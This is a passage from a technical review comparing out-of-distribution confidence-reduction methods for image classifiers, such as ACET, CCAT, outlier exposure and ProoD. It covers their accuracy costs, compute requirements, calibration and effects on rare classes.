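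However, overlap can't explain the ACET results. Training on noise reduced accuracy more than training on photographs on both CIFAR datasets, although a photograph has practically no chance of lying within 0.3 of a uniform noise image at every pixel value. The adversarial search is a more likely cause. To keep its confidence low throughout a ball, the network has to respond less to fine pixel patterns, and some of those patterns may also help it distinguish cats from dogs. Training on photographs may offset part of the lost accuracy by teaching the network useful features.

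It is still unclear why ACET did not appear to reduce accuracy in 2018. Hein and colleagues used smoother noise, and their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had less accuracy to lose because its error rate was more than 1.5 times that of the later network.

### CCAT's accuracy, with and without rejection

CCAT alters the labelled images themselves, so one would expect it to cost more. Stutz and colleagues report these errors on unaltered images when the classifier has to answer every time:

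| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial, half of each batch unaltered | 0.5% | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, whole batch altered | 0.5% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| CCAT | 0.3% | 2.9% | 10.1% |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT adds 1.8 points to the error, about a fifth of what adversarial training adds with the same share of altered images. Both increases are larger than chance would usually produce. CCAT's increase doesn't depend much on ρ, which sets how steeply the target falls. Across seven settings of ρ, the error stayed between 9.2% and 10.1%, always above that of ordinary training. On SVHN, CCAT was slightly more accurate than ordinary training at every setting.

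On CIFAR-10, CCAT has a higher error than ordinary training without rejection, but a lower error with it. At the threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified images, the error among accepted images is 6.7% for CCAT and 7.4% for ordinary training. CCAT achieves this by rejecting more images. The published error rates imply that it rejects about 4.6% of unaltered test images, compared with 2.0% for ordinary training. CCAT accepts and correctly labels about 89.0% of all images, and the ordinary network about 90.8%. CCAT is the better choice if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

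### Counting passes through the network

A training pass consists of a forward computation, which produces the prediction, and a backward computation, which produces the gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per labelled image in each epoch. The other methods need more:

| Method | Passes per labelled image and epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| CEDA, or outlier exposure with one outlier per labelled image | 2 |
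| CCAT, 40 search steps | 21 |
| Adversarial training on the whole batch, 40 search steps | 41 |
| ACET, 40 search steps | 42 |

ACET uses 42 passes per labelled image: one for the image itself, 40 for the search near a noise image and one to train on the result. CCAT also uses 42 passes for each unaltered image, but its altered images come from the labelled data and count towards the epoch, so it averages 21 per labelled image. CCAT's search also repeats the forward computation after every step to check whether the step helped.

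These counts somewhat overstate the training time, because a search step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. If the forward pass, the pixel gradients and the weight gradients each take about the same time, ACET takes about 29 times as long as ordinary training, rather than 42. Hein and colleagues describe ACET's complexity as similar to that of adversarial training.

Fine-tuning with outliers takes far less computation than ACET. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 100 epochs and fine-tuned them for 10. With one outlier per labelled image, fine-tuning adds the equivalent of 20 ordinary epochs, or 20% of the original training. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, training and fine-tuning together take 6 million passes, compared with 210 million for 100 epochs of ACET. If the classifier is already trained, only the 1 million fine-tuning passes remain.

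Training with outliers from the start gave lower error and better detection than fine-tuning, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it takes less time and sometimes less graphics memory. AOE, the method of Wan and colleagues, should add little training time to outlier exposure, since its softer targets come from the network's own predictions on the outliers and need no adversarial search.

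ACET would train faster with a shorter search. A search with n steps needs n + 2 passes per labelled image, so 10 steps would take 12 passes and a single step would take 3. But a short search can miss confident inputs, as it did in the tests of CCAT, and a network trained with one may learn to make it fail while remaining confident elsewhere in the ball. ACET's search already seemed to fail partway through some training runs with 40 steps, so there isn't much room to shorten it.

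Testing these networks properly also takes a lot of computation. Meinke and Hein's attack around uniform noise took 5 million search steps per network, as many passes through the network as 100 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues' two main gradient attacks on 1,000 test images took 21 million steps in total for a single type of perturbation.

Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD, a certified training method, has to use shallow ones. Meinke and colleagues note that this limits its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 91%, and that its network still needs more memory than a standard 50-layer one. ProoD avoids most of the loss in accuracy, but its users have to train and run a second network.

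### Lower confidence on valid inputs

Test error doesn't reveal whether a classifier has become too cautious. On average, noise training did not make it so. Hein and colleagues report mean confidence on the test sets as well as error, and the difference between mean confidence and accuracy gives the average overconfidence:

| Trained on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8 points | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |
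| CIFAR-100 | 7.1 points | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |

On average, the networks became slightly less overconfident on real images, but CCU's confidence fell much too far on many of them. Meinke and Hein found that its confidence was below 11% on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, where a uniform prediction would give 10%. That is almost as many images as CCU misclassifies (5.8% of the test set). Rejecting every input with confidence this low would discard about one in 19 valid CIFAR-10 images. Predictions were similarly close to uniform on 1.3% of CIFAR-100 test images and on none of the MNIST test images.

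Setting λ too high can also make confidence too low. A value of 1, which Meinke and Hein used, assumes that half of all inputs are outliers. Suppose there is actually one outlier per 100 valid inputs. If a clear image has the same probability density under the valid and outlier distributions, the ideal network with λ = 1 gives it a confidence of 55%, although its label would be right about 99% of the time. A user who can reasonably estimate how common outliers are can set λ to match, but lowering λ also weakens the penalty for confidence on outliers.

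Calibration tests can hide this problem. Half of the inputs in the calibration test of Hendrycks and colleagues were outliers, so it rewarded lower confidence far more than a test on valid images would. The improvement they found is useful for a system that expects many outliers, but it doesn't establish that confidence is accurate on the classifier's own task. (They also report that training with outliers from the start lowered the calibration error from 9.50% to 6.15%. Those numbers are identical to the FPR95 values given just before them, so they look like a copying error.)

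ProoD lets its user adjust the balance directly. Meinke and colleagues built its detector on the assumption that outliers are as common as valid inputs, but found that this tends to make its estimate of p(in|x) quite low. They correct for this by adding a constant Δ to the detector's logit, which multiplies the estimated odds that an input is in-distribution by $e^\Delta$.

Suppose the main classifier is 99% confident in a real image but the detector gives it only a 50% chance of being in-distribution. With ten classes, the combined confidence is 54.5%. Adding Δ = 3 to the detector's logit raises it to 94.8%, but the same shift weakens the guarantee. If the certified maximum of p(in|x) around some outlier is 14% before the shift, the limit on confidence there rises from 22.6% to 78.9%. Meinke and colleagues chose Δ using the training outliers instead of learning it during training, which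 would have made it so large that the guarantee disappeared.

### Rare classes and unusual examples

The penalty affects a rare class more, because the class has fewer labelled images to offset the outliers. The formula for the ideal prediction shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are ten classes, including a common one that makes up 18% of the labelled data and a rare one that makes up 1%. Both form equally compact clusters that don't overlap, so the in-distribution density is 0.18 in the common cluster and 0.01 in the rare one, in suitable units. Suppose also that the weighted outlier density is 0.05 in both.

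The ideal confidence is then 80% for a typical image of the common class and 25% for a typical image of the rare one, although both have a clear label. A threshold of 50% would reject every typical image of the rare class. Accuracy would not reflect this, because the ideal network still gives the correct label the highest confidence.

Using the class frequencies as the target, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for imbalanced classes, could hurt accuracy more than a uniform target in this example. If the weighted outlier density rises to 0.1, the frequency target gives the rare class 10% and the common class 16% on a typical image of the rare class, so the network picks the wrong label. The uniform target gives them 18% and 9%, so the network still picks the right label. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can't test this, because both datasets have the same number of images in every class.

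The same calculation applies to valid images taken under unusual conditions. If photographs of cats in clear weather are 100 times as dense as the weighted outliers around them, the ideal confidence is 99%. For cats in fog, which are rarer in the training data, the two densities might be equal, and the ideal confidence would drop to 55%.

Detecting outliers can conflict with generalizing well. A detector should flag images unlike the training data, but a classifier should still recognize a cat in fog. Low-confidence training uses one confidence score for both, so an unfamiliar object and a familiar one in unfamiliar conditions can get the same score. Some choices of outlier make the conflict worse. Hendrycks and colleagues tried using training images with added noise as outliers but abandoned the approach, which directly trains the network to give low confidence to grainy photographs of familiar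 objects.

CCAT's error rates on corrupted images cover only the images it accepted, so they omit any that it labelled correctly but rejected. A fair test would also report how many corrupted images the classifier both accepted and labelled correctly.

ProoD takes its label from the main classifier and uses the detector only to lower the confidence. If an image of a cat in fog falls below the confidence threshold, a person can still check the classifier's ranked list of labels.
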